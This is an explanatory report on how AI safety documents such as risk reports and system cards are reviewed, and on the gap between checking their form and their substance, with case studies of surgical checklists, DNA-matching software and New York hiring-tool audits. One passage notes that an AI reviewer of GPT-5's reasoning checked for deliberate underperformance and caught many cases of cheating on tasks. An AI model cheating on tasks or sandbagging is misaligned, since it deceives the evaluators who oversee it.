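# Reviewers who check the form of compliance rather than its substance

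## The documents AI developers produce and who reviews them

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish a growing number of safety documents. Some describe a model and its test results, some estimate the harm it could do, and some set out what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Laws in California and the European Union now require several of them. Customers, investors and the public rely heavily on these documents because hardly anyone outside a company can examine its systems directly.

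Other people then review the documents. A reviewer can approve a document after confirming only that it exists and has the right sections, without learning whether its contents are true. Accountants and safety inspectors have long called this box-ticking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists the risk that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise" among the most urgent dangers for the new field.

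### The artefacts

An artefact is a document or record that a rule, a standard or a company's own policy requires. Five kinds matter most for AI safety.

The oldest of these documents is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- to two-page record to accompany every released machine-learning model. Developers were then releasing face detectors and similar tools with very little information about how well they worked and for whom, and the people the tools failed were often the first to find out. The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It should establish what a model is for and how its performance differs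 between, say, older women and younger men. The two worked examples were a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Developers could decide how much to disclose; the section on model details, for instance, was not "a requirement to compromise private information". *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, points out that the template also has no dedicated place for safety tests or risk assessments.

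A system card covers a released product and its safety tests. The product includes the model and the filters, standing instructions and tools that the developer has put around it, which can change what a user can do with it. The card should establish what the product can do, which dangers the developer looked for and what the tests found. Companies use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. Brundage and colleagues note that many "model cards" discuss the whole system, and the reverse also happens.

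A risk assessment estimates how likely certain harms are, given what a model can do and which protections surround it. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is a current example. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is divided by type of risk, by threat model (an account of how the harm would come about) and by the AI models concerned. For each it gives capabilities, behaviour, protections and an overall level of risk. It covers dangers including AI systems acting on their own, AI that automates AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. The report describes the situation on July 15, about a month before publication, a gap Mowshowitz considers quite long these days.

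In a safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to what it will do when it finds them, so that it makes this decision before a profitable model is ready for release. California law requires large developers to publish such a framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists some of the topics the law expects the framework to cover, including the company's approach to assessing catastrophic risk, its dealings with third parties and its protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it elsewhere.

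A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice came to AI from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The writer of a safety case has to reach a conclusion and show the reasoning, whereas a system card can report a worrying test result and leave readers to interpret it. In practice, safety cases overlap with risk assessments, since a risk assessment that argues for a "very low" risk serves much the same purpose.

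### Claim, evidence and argument

All these documents contain claims, which are statements that could be true or false. "We take biological risk seriously" is barely a claim, because it is hard to say what would make it false. Evidence is whatever the developer offers to support a claim, such as a test result, a log, a survey of staff or an expert's judgement. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and developers often leave it unwritten.

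Suppose a developer claims in its risk assessment that its filter, a program that screens users' requests and stops some before the model can answer, blocks at least 99% of dangerous biology requests. The evidence is a test in which the developer's staff sent the filter a collection of dangerous requests and counted how many it stopped. The argument has to show that the result also applies to requests from real users. It works only if the collection resembles what a malicious person would type and the product uses the same filter that was tested.

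METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about the model's performance in use inside the company. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the report counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could automate all of it.

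METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Saying only that it agreed would have been accurate, but would have left out the more useful finding that Anthropic's case for the conclusion was inadequate.

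One section can also contain several claims that deserve different judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August edition of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

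Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. Up to the end of 2025, outside reviewers mostly did evaluation, in part because companies had seldom made claims specific enough to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes designing outside assessments to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

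### The reviewers and what they see

Reviewers differ most in what the developer lets them look at. Brundage and colleagues use four terms for this:

| Access | What the reviewer can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the reviewer's own inputs |
| Gray-box | The above, plus a partial view of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning |
| White-box | The above, plus the model's weights, architecture and full internal activity |
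| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, source code, internal documents, logs, versions without safeguards |

**Internal teams** can in principle see all the documents a developer produces. They check code, training data and model quality, and assess whether the company complies with outside rules. But according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and outsiders do not regard such audits as independent. Pressure to meet a launch date can also push a safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early.

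Everyone else is a third-party reviewer: a person or body outside the developer that assesses its systems, documents or conduct.

**Paid auditors** are firms that examine a company's records, systems and claims for a fee and give an opinion on whether the information is accurate or the company meets a standard. Information security auditing is well established, and some leading AI developers use it. The European Union also has "notified bodies", organisations that member states designate to assess certain high-risk AI products, such as facial recognition. Verma and colleagues describe these bodies' work as a mixture of testing and checking technical documents and risk procedures.

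The business of auditing the most capable models for safety is only starting. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, doubts that documents alone will ever be enough. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

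**Independent evaluators** are mostly research organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and government testing bodies in Britain and the United States. Payment does not clearly distinguish them from auditors, since OpenAI offers it to all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result. An evaluator's independence depends on the terms of its relationship with the AI company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that the company neither own nor govern the evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, and that the evaluator keep full editorial control.

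As of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user and seldom got more than a few weeks. A few had more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements, which let outsiders see different things. In the first, outside teams run their own tests on early versions of a model, sometimes with safeguards removed or with the model's reasoning visible. In the second, methodology reviewers read how OpenAI ran its experiments and recommend changes. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, because few outsiders could have repeated the large-scale retraining that the test required. In the third, subject experts try tasks from their own field and fill in a survey about how much the model helped. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

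Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies in the autumn of 2026. Until then, they had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In September, the heads of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that these agreements fall short of employee-level access but welcomed the choice of assessors.

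Evaluators now see far more than the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but readers of the public version still have to take a good deal on trust.

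**Regulators** mostly receive documents. Large developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The European AI Office also receives incident reports, and it can ask a developer for information or for access to a model to test it. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that have not signed the EU's code of practice may face more of these requests, because the office knows less about how they comply.

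**Automated graders** are programs, usually language models, that score or approve work against stated criteria. They can read far more than a human team could, but only what they are given. A grader that is given a finished report has only the developer's account of the test. Graders can also be given raw evidence. In METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, an AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning. It helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating on tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists both this review and a simpler tool, a checklist that OpenAI filled in about its own model. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though METR was relying on OpenAI's word.

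### Three reviews of the same claim

Suppose the invented developer sends out its risk assessment for review, and the assessment says that a filter blocks at least 99% of dangerous biology requests. One reviewer confirms that the document has a section on the filter. Another reads the section's account of the test, checking where the requests came from and what the staff counted as a block. A third gets access to the filter, sends it dangerous requests and counts how many get through. All three write "approved" on their forms, but their approvals mean different things.

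## The difference between checking form and checking substance

Suppose the invented developer's filter stops only 80% of dangerous biology requests, although its risk assessment gives a figure of at least 99%. The first reviewer would still have approved the risk assessment, having checked only that it had a section on the filter. The third reviewer, who sent the filter dangerous requests, would almost certainly have noticed the discrepancy, since about one in five would have got through.

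### A counterfactual test

A review checks substance when it would be less likely to pass the artefact if the claim were false. If the verdict would be the same either way, the review checks only form.

The test applies to one review and one claim at a time. A reviewer who looks at the dates in a test log may be checking the substance of "we tested the filter in June" but only the form of "the filter blocks at least 99%". The effort a review takes is a poor guide to whether it checks substance. Someone can spend a month comparing 300 pages with a template and learn nothing about the filter, while typing one dangerous request to see whether the model answers takes a minute.

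A reviewer who imagines that the claim is false must also imagine what the developer would have done about it. A developer with a weak filter might publish the true, lower figure, leave the section out, or write 99% anyway. A reviewer who only reads the document can refuse approval in the first two cases but will be fooled in the third. How much a check reveals therefore depends partly on how developers behave, which is influenced by what they stand to lose by lying.

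### Six levels of checking

Most real reviews fall between the first reviewer's and the third's. Suppose the risk assessment reports that staff sent the filter 2,000 dangerous requests and that it blocked 1,984 of them, or 99.2%. A reviewer could examine this claim at six levels.

At the lowest level, the reviewer confirms that a risk assessment exists and has a section on the filter. This check catches a developer that has written nothing.

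The reviewer next checks for completeness, confirming that the section contains every required item, such as the number of requests, the date, the version of the filter and the definition of a block. A developer that never ran a test now has to leave gaps or invent details, and some people who would write a vague paragraph will not make up a date and a sample size.

At the third level, the reviewer checks internal consistency by comparing parts of the document with each other. If an appendix lists 1,884 blocked requests, the rate is 94.2%, so one of the figures must be wrong. This check catches slips and careless invention, but it misses false figures that someone has carefully made consistent.

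The reviewer can then compare the document with the underlying records, in this case the log of the test. Suppose the log contains 2,120 requests, of which the filter blocked 1,984. Staff left 120 of the unblocked requests out of the count because they thought them badly worded. With those requests included, the block rate is 93.6%.

The log could be accurate but out of date. At the fifth level, the reviewer reruns the developer's test by sending the same 2,000 requests to the filter customers use today. If the developer loosened the filter after launch because it was blocking biology students, the new result might be 91%.

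Those 2,000 requests may also have been too easy. At the sixth level, the reviewer runs an independent test with new requests, perhaps in other languages or split across several innocent-looking messages, and finds that the filter stops 80% of them.

A higher level of checking does not necessarily include the lower ones. A reviewer who runs a fresh test without looking at any records may be testing a stricter version of the filter than customers get. A fresh test can also be too small to reveal failures. If it uses only 20 requests, a filter that stops 95% of the requests it should block will stop all 20 about 36% of the time. The upper levels also require access, skill and sometimes a lot of computing power.

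### How much an approval should change a reader's mind

One number captures how informative an approval is. Take the chance that the review passes the artefact when the claim is true, and divide it by the chance that the review passes it when the claim is false:

ratio = P(pass | claim true) ÷ P(pass | claim false)

A review's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it approves true claims divided by the rate at which it approves false ones. At a ratio of 1, the review approves both equally often, so an approval carries no information and the review is purely a check of form. The higher the ratio, the more an approval should raise a reader's confidence. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

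Suppose a reader starts out 80% confident in the claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. A lenient review passes 99% of true claims and 97% of false ones. Its ratio is about 1.02, so the odds rise to about 4.08 to 1 and the reader's confidence to about 80.3%. A more searching review passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its ratio is 4.5, the odds become 18 to 1, and confidence rises to about 94.7%. The same calculation is easier to picture with 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true:

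| | Lenient review | Searching review |
|---|---|---|
| True claims approved, out of 800 | 792 | 720 |
| False claims approved, out of 200 | 194 | 40 |
| Share of approved claims that are true | 80.3% | 94.7% |

The searching review rejects more true claims than the lenient one, 80 compared with 8. Developers with good filters will complain, with some justification, and somebody has to pay for a second review.

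Strictness alone does not help a reviewer tell true claims from false ones. A reviewer who rejects half of all documents for bad formatting will seem strict, but if true and false claims are equally likely to be badly formatted, the reviewer rejects both at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is still 1.

By the same calculation, customers who mistake the lenient reviewer's approval for the searching reviewer's will be about 95% confident when the evidence justifies about 80%. The extra 15 percentage points are false assurance, even though the claim may well be true.

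The denominator of the ratio is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of the false claims a reviewer has passed. One remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. The result also depends on how false the claims are. For example, a new test will nearly always expose a filter that stops only half of dangerous requests, but will often fail to expose one that stops 98.5%.

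### Related failures

People use several other terms for safety documents that mislead. They overlap with checking only the form, but each describes a different fault.

| Failure | What happens | Example with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone knowingly makes a false claim | Staff measure 80% and write 99% |
| Honest error | Someone makes a false claim in good faith | A script counts every request that timed out as a block |
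| Goodhart's law | A measure becomes less informative once people aim for it | Engineers adjust the filter until it stops the 2,000 test requests, and it does no better on new ones |
| Regulatory capture | An official serves the industry instead of the public | An inspector who hopes for a job at the company finds a rate of 80% and approves the filter anyway |
| Safetywashing | A company presents its work as doing more for safety than it does | The company advertises as "safety research" a project to make the filter cheaper to run |
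| Audit washing | A company uses a weak audit to win trust | The company pays a firm to check the document's headings, then calls the filter "independently audited" |

Checking only form is a fault in the review, unlike fraud and honest error, which are faults in the claim. A reviewer who looks only at headings has checked only form, even if every claim in the document turns out to be true. Even a fairly diligent reviewer can miss a problem caused by Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. A reported score of 99% can be accurate, match the log and come out the same when the reviewer repeats the test, while the problem appears only on new requests.

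The captured inspector checked the substance and then ignored the result, so better tests would not help there. Audit washing usually starts from a check of form, but false assurance can arise without audit washing. Readers can make too much of a modest review even when the company describes it accurately.

### Why organisations settle for form

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt departments, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Having them brings legitimacy, which helps an organisation get money and survive, whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan used the term decoupling for the resulting gap between an organisation's official structure of offices and rules and what its people do all day. They wrote, for example, that hospitals treat patients rather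 than cure them, and that schools produce students rather than learning. Close inspection would make these inconsistencies public, so organisations keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony.

Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because that makes for a more stable relationship than inspection does. Meyer and Rowan expected this most where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but "legal action cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate." The safety of an AI model is probably hard to judge too, at least until people agree on how to measure it.

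None of this requires dishonesty, and a document that looks empty is not necessarily a lie. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that such ceremonies create as "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to the official picture also work informally to make things turn out well.

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Power (1997) traced the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, the environment and teaching. To satisfy these demands, organisations build systems and records that an auditor can check, and the auditor often examines those systems more closely than the work itself. Following this pattern, an auditor of the invented filter would confirm that the company has a procedure for testing filters and that somebody signed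 off each step.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) examines how employers and courts interpret American civil rights law in the workplace. Laws against discrimination leave it rather unclear what an employer must do to comply. Employers respond with visible signs of compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers then spread from firm to firm. Judges come to accept these policies and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they work. Edelman calls this the endogeneity of law, meaning that the organisations subject to a law end up shaping what it means.

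Meyer and Rowan, Power, and Edelman disagree about whether a symbolic structure can later become substantive. Meyer and Rowan treat the gap between structure and work as stable. They take no position on whether it makes organisations less effective overall, and think good faith might even help in the long run. Power expects audits to change organisations, though often towards whatever an auditor can check. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he answers critics with a model of the audit trail as "a formative process". Edelman allows that a symbolic structure can also be effective, but employers have little reason to make it effective when courts defer to its mere presence.

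If Meyer and Rowan are right, a safety framework that a company adopted for show may stay that way for years. On the other two accounts, it may turn into real safety practice, or into an efficient way of producing records. A reviewer can't tell which has happened from the framework's existence alone, and has to look at the company's work.

### Surgical checklists

Surgical checklists are a hard case for the definition, and there is some data on what happens when a promising one becomes a public requirement. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles. The surgical team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

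Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

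These hospitals did much more than fill in a form. Each had a local investigator in charge, support from management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each investigator where the hospital was falling short, and visited every site. Practice changed too. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward. Staff took all six safety steps the researchers measured for 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%.

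The study had no control group, so something other than the checklist may have contributed. Staff may have been more careful because they knew about the study, although the results held whether or not a data collector was in the room. One hospital took all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% after, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which the researchers could not measure, might explain the drop, as might chance or some other change at the hospital.

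Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

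The two results conflict less than they appear to. In Ontario about 61% of the procedures were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals of the earlier study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the earlier study's four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was also not statistically significant. The Ontario study also took complications from administrative records, which can miss some. Its figures are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a real but modest benefit is possible, though anything like the near-halving found in 2009 is very unlikely.

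Ontario hospitals nonetheless reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. In each hospital a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether the team had completed it. The Hospitalist published remarks from the editorial that accompanied the study under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues point out that staff at a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among the patients whose checklist was complete, but that is weak evidence that completing it saved them, because staff may have skipped items in the most desperate cases.

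A surgical checklist can check substance in the operating room, where a nurse who asks whether the patient has had antibiotics, and hears that the answer is no, can hold up the operation. The ministry's count checks only form, because a team that stops to look and a team that ticks the boxes from memory send in the same record. The definition therefore has to apply to the review rather than the artefact, since the same checklist can be used for both kinds of check.

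The compliance figures in the Ontario study were close to 100% at nearly every hospital, so they could not have helped anyone tell a careful hospital from a careless one. The study does not prove that teams ticked boxes without looking, because the researchers did not observe operations. They also considered that the checklist might be less effective than the early studies had suggested.

### A signed statement that nobody tests

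Suppose a regulator asks only that an executive sign the claim about the filter. An official checks for the signature and files the document without testing anything. If executives have nothing to lose by lying, this checks only form. Perhaps 95% of them would sign whether the claim was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who was 80% confident in the claim should stay at 80%.

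If a false statement can bring a heavy fine, as under some of the new AI laws, fewer executives will sign one. Say that 95% still sign when the claim is true but only 40% when it is false. The ratio is now about 2.4, and the signature alone should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to about 90%. The official still just looks for a signature, but by the counterfactual test this has become a check of substance, because the official would be less likely to find one if the claim were false.

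The counterfactual test classifies the official's work by the state of the law. This may seem odd, but it is more useful than classifying the work by what the official looks at, which would put the informative signature and the worthless one in the same class.

The benefit has limits. A fine deters only people who think they might get caught, so someone has to be able to discover the truth, whether through an accident, a whistleblower or a lawsuit. The claim also has to be specific enough to be false, because an executive can sign "we take biological risk seriously" without worrying. And a signature does little to prevent honest errors, though a nervous executive may ask for the test to be rerun before signing.

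### The case for checks of form

Checks of form are quick and inexpensive. The hospitals in the 2009 study introduced the checklist within a month, and Haynes and colleagues found that this "proved neither costly nor lengthy." A regulator with a handful of staff can find out in an afternoon which companies have failed to file a risk assessment, which is useful to know. A required heading can also prompt the writer to do the work, much as the checklist prompted surgical teams to give antibiotics on time.

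Checks of form also make comparison easier. Reviewers will nearly always agree on whether a document gives a sample size, while experts may disagree for months about whether a risk is low. If every developer has to report the number of test requests, the test date and the definition of a block, an outsider can at least see that one company tested its filter with 2,000 requests and another with 50.

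The third advantage is that they create a record. A later investigator can test a specific figure with a date and a signature, and the person who signed it can be held responsible if it is false. Records can even expose the weakness of the rule that produced them. Urbach and colleagues could test Ontario's policy because nearly every hospital could tell them when it had introduced the checklist.

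A regulator can keep all of these advantages without using the word "approved". If it stamps a risk assessment "received, all sections present" instead, readers have no reason to think that anyone has tested the filter.

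## Audit requirements that can be met without a meaningful test

A reviewer who wants more than a complete set of headings usually needs a rule that requires it. Suppose a regulation tells a developer to "address the reliability of its filter". The developer can comply by writing a paragraph about reliability, and a reviewer who asks for a test on new requests has no grounds to insist. If the regulation instead requires a test on 1,000 requests its engineers have never seen, the reviewer can withhold approval until the results arrive.

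Researchers have examined this problem with DNA-matching software in American crime laboratories and automated hiring tools in New York City, two fields where audits are already routine.

### A standard for DNA-matching software

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well a suspect's DNA fits such a mixture. It outputs a likelihood ratio, much like the one for reviews in the previous section. This ratio is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, announced in March 2025 that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

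The analyst also has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample before running the program, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio a great deal.

Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, and the tests should establish its limits. A laboratory might find, for example, that the program is reliable for mixtures of DNA from up to four people and decide not to use it for five. Federal courts in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories had tested. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the evidence, so a claim of compliance can help get a DNA match before a jury.

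One of those standards is ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) asked whether a laboratory could comply with it and still miss the standard's aims. They analysed five test reports on STRmix, dated 2016 to 2024, from laboratories in New York City (two reports), Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They listed every action the standard says a laboratory "shall" take, chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was unclear, and looked in each report for a passage that would satisfy each requirement.

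They then used qualitative coding, which means labelling passages by theme and grouping the labels. They coded the standard and its factsheet to work out what a good audit should achieve, and the five reports to see what the laboratories had done. Finally, they reread the standard to find the wording that allowed any gap between the two.

All five reports could pass as compliant. Jin and colleagues nevertheless found shortfalls at every stage of the audit:

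| Stage | Aim of the standard | Example of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two reports gave the software the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate |
| Setting expectations | Define acceptable performance in advance | Reports called results "high" or "close" without giving a threshold |
| Measuring performance | Run repeated tests on varied samples | All five tested accuracy only on samples from one person, the easiest kind |
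| Judging the results | Decide which samples the software should not handle | No report used the failures it observed to rule out any type of sample |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check and repeat the work | Reports described test mixtures as "varying", often without giving the range |

In the Maryland laboratory's tests, the software's false positive rate reached 1.3% and its false negative rate reached 16%. A false positive links someone to a sample that does not contain their DNA, and a false negative misses someone whose DNA is there. The laboratory concluded in its report that the software had performed "as expected", but it had never written down what it expected, so a reader cannot tell what rate would have counted as a failure.

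### One requirement and how to meet it

ASB 018 requires laboratories to evaluate user-set inputs that vary from run to run. On the permissive reading, any experiment that changes one such input is enough. A laboratory could take a mixture from three people, run the software once with the correct number of contributors and once with four, and note that the likelihood ratio fell. The laboratory would then know which way the ratio moved in one case, but not how often its analysts pick the wrong number or how often a wrong number makes the software implicate an innocent person.

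Another requirement covers accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. Sensitivity is how reliably the software identifies people who contributed, specificity is how reliably it excludes people who did not, and precision is how little the result changes between repeated runs. A laboratory can measure all of these after telling the software the true number of contributors. It can therefore meet both requirements without measuring the software's error rate when a real analyst uses it, which is what a jury would want to know. Jin and colleagues say this happens because the standard treats connected parts of an audit as separate items.

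The omission matters because analysts often misjudge the number of people in a mixture. New York's 2021 report used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false negatives occurred in such mixtures. A laboratory that supplied the correct number would have missed this problem. For some other false negatives, the report stated that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and rerun the software, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts notice them.

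By the counterfactual test, a reviewer who confirms that a laboratory has met the requirement on user inputs checks only form when it comes to reliability. The reviewer would reach the same verdict whether analysts' mistakes hardly affected the results or ruined half of them.

Vague verbs create a similar problem. Laboratories must "address" precision and "consider" the effect of assuming the wrong number of contributors. Palm Beach addressed the precision of version 2.6.2 without measuring it, by citing its earlier tests of version 2.4 and its work on sensitivity and specificity. An AI company could just as easily keep a promise in its safety framework to "consider" outside advice.

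The standard also leaves important terms undefined. Laboratories must perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard neither sets a minimum nor requires them to set one, so Jin and colleagues accepted two samples as enough. The tests should reveal the software's "limitations", but only the factsheet explains that these are limits on the kinds of DNA profile the program works for, and the standard does not require laboratories to record them. A laboratory cannot fail the requirement that it test no conditions beyond those in the "developmental" validation. That validation is normally the developer's job, but the standard defines it so broadly that the laboratory's own tests can count as part of it.

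Jin and colleagues deliberately read the wording generously, so their study shows what it permits, but an accrediting body might be stricter. Only the Maryland report contains a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three of the others are older than the standard, so it would be unfair to accuse those laboratories of exploiting loopholes in it. The team estimates that around 100 such reports exist but could find only five in the public repository. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, and their experience influenced which practices the team examined.

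However, the dates are also evidence against the standard. If a laboratory could satisfy it with a report written years earlier, the standard required little that the laboratory did not already do. That would be fine if the older reports had met the standard's aims.

### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing in July 2023, is much more exact about what an auditor must calculate. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has been audited for bias within the past year, the public can see information about the audit, and the people concerned have received notice. The employer must hire an independent auditor.

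The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most successful group gives the group's impact ratio. Here is an invented employer with two groups of applicants:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 100 |
| Put forward by the tool | 100 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
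| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 |

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule of thumb, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. This employer's ratio of 0.90 is above that threshold. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

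If a tool gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Two groups might have equal shares above the median while nearly all of the top 5% come from one of them. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then interview hardly anyone from the other group.

### Missing data and invented data

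Suppose another 30 people applied to the invented employer without giving their race. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation and lists their number separately, so the published impact ratio stays at 0.90 whatever their race or results. If all 30 were Black and the tool rejected every one of them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 130, or 34.6%, and the impact ratio would be 0.69. If 10 of them were Black, the same proportion as among applicants who gave their race, and the tool rejected those 10 but put forward half of the remaining 20, the ratio would be 0.82.

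In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to real audits. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published under the law up to November 2024 and found 116. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the audits do sometimes report unwelcome results. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for.

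In the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone missing belonged to the group in question, and 28% could have been if the missing people resembled the known applicants. Both figures assume the worst possible selection rate for that group and unchanged rates for the others. They show that a reassuring ratio is often compatible with a violation of the four-fifths rule, but not that the tools discriminated in 70% or even 28% of cases.

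When an employer has too little data from real use, the law allows "test data" instead. Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% relied on it, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the hiring tool does. An audit that uses them is almost purely a check of form, because its result would be much the same for a fair tool and a badly biased one.

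Even when an audit relies on data from real use, the auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Employers also set different cut-off scores, so a tool that treats groups evenly at one company may not do so at another.

Some companies still drew strong conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect.

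### When a missing audit proves nothing

The first large study of compliance took place about five months after the law came into force. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search 391 employers' websites. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13.

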